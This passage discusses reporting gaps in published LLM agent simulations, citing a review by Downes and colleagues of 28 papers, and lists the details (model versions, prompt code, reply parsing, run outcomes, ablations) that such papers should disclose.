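Other researchers can repeat these tests only if they know what the agents received and how the program handled the replies. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations and found that none fully specified its main call to the language model. About 77% of the details on building prompts and interpreting outputs were at least partly missing, and 93% of the papers did not report how often the program failed to read a reply. One person made these judgements, so the percentages are approximate. Downes and colleagues propose adding the missing details to ODD, an established template for describing agent-based models.

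A paper about interacting agents should publish at least the following:

- the exact model versions, settings and dates of use
- the code that builds the prompt, with a complete example of the text an agent received in the middle of a run
- the rules for memory, visibility and turn order
- the method for turning replies into actions, including retries, default actions and how often each occurred
- every nudge or human intervention
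- the definition of interaction, with the share of runs that met it under each scaffold the researchers tried
- the outcome of every run, including those that stalled
- the results of the removals, paraphrases, reversals, model swaps and simple-agent baselines, including those that weaken the claim
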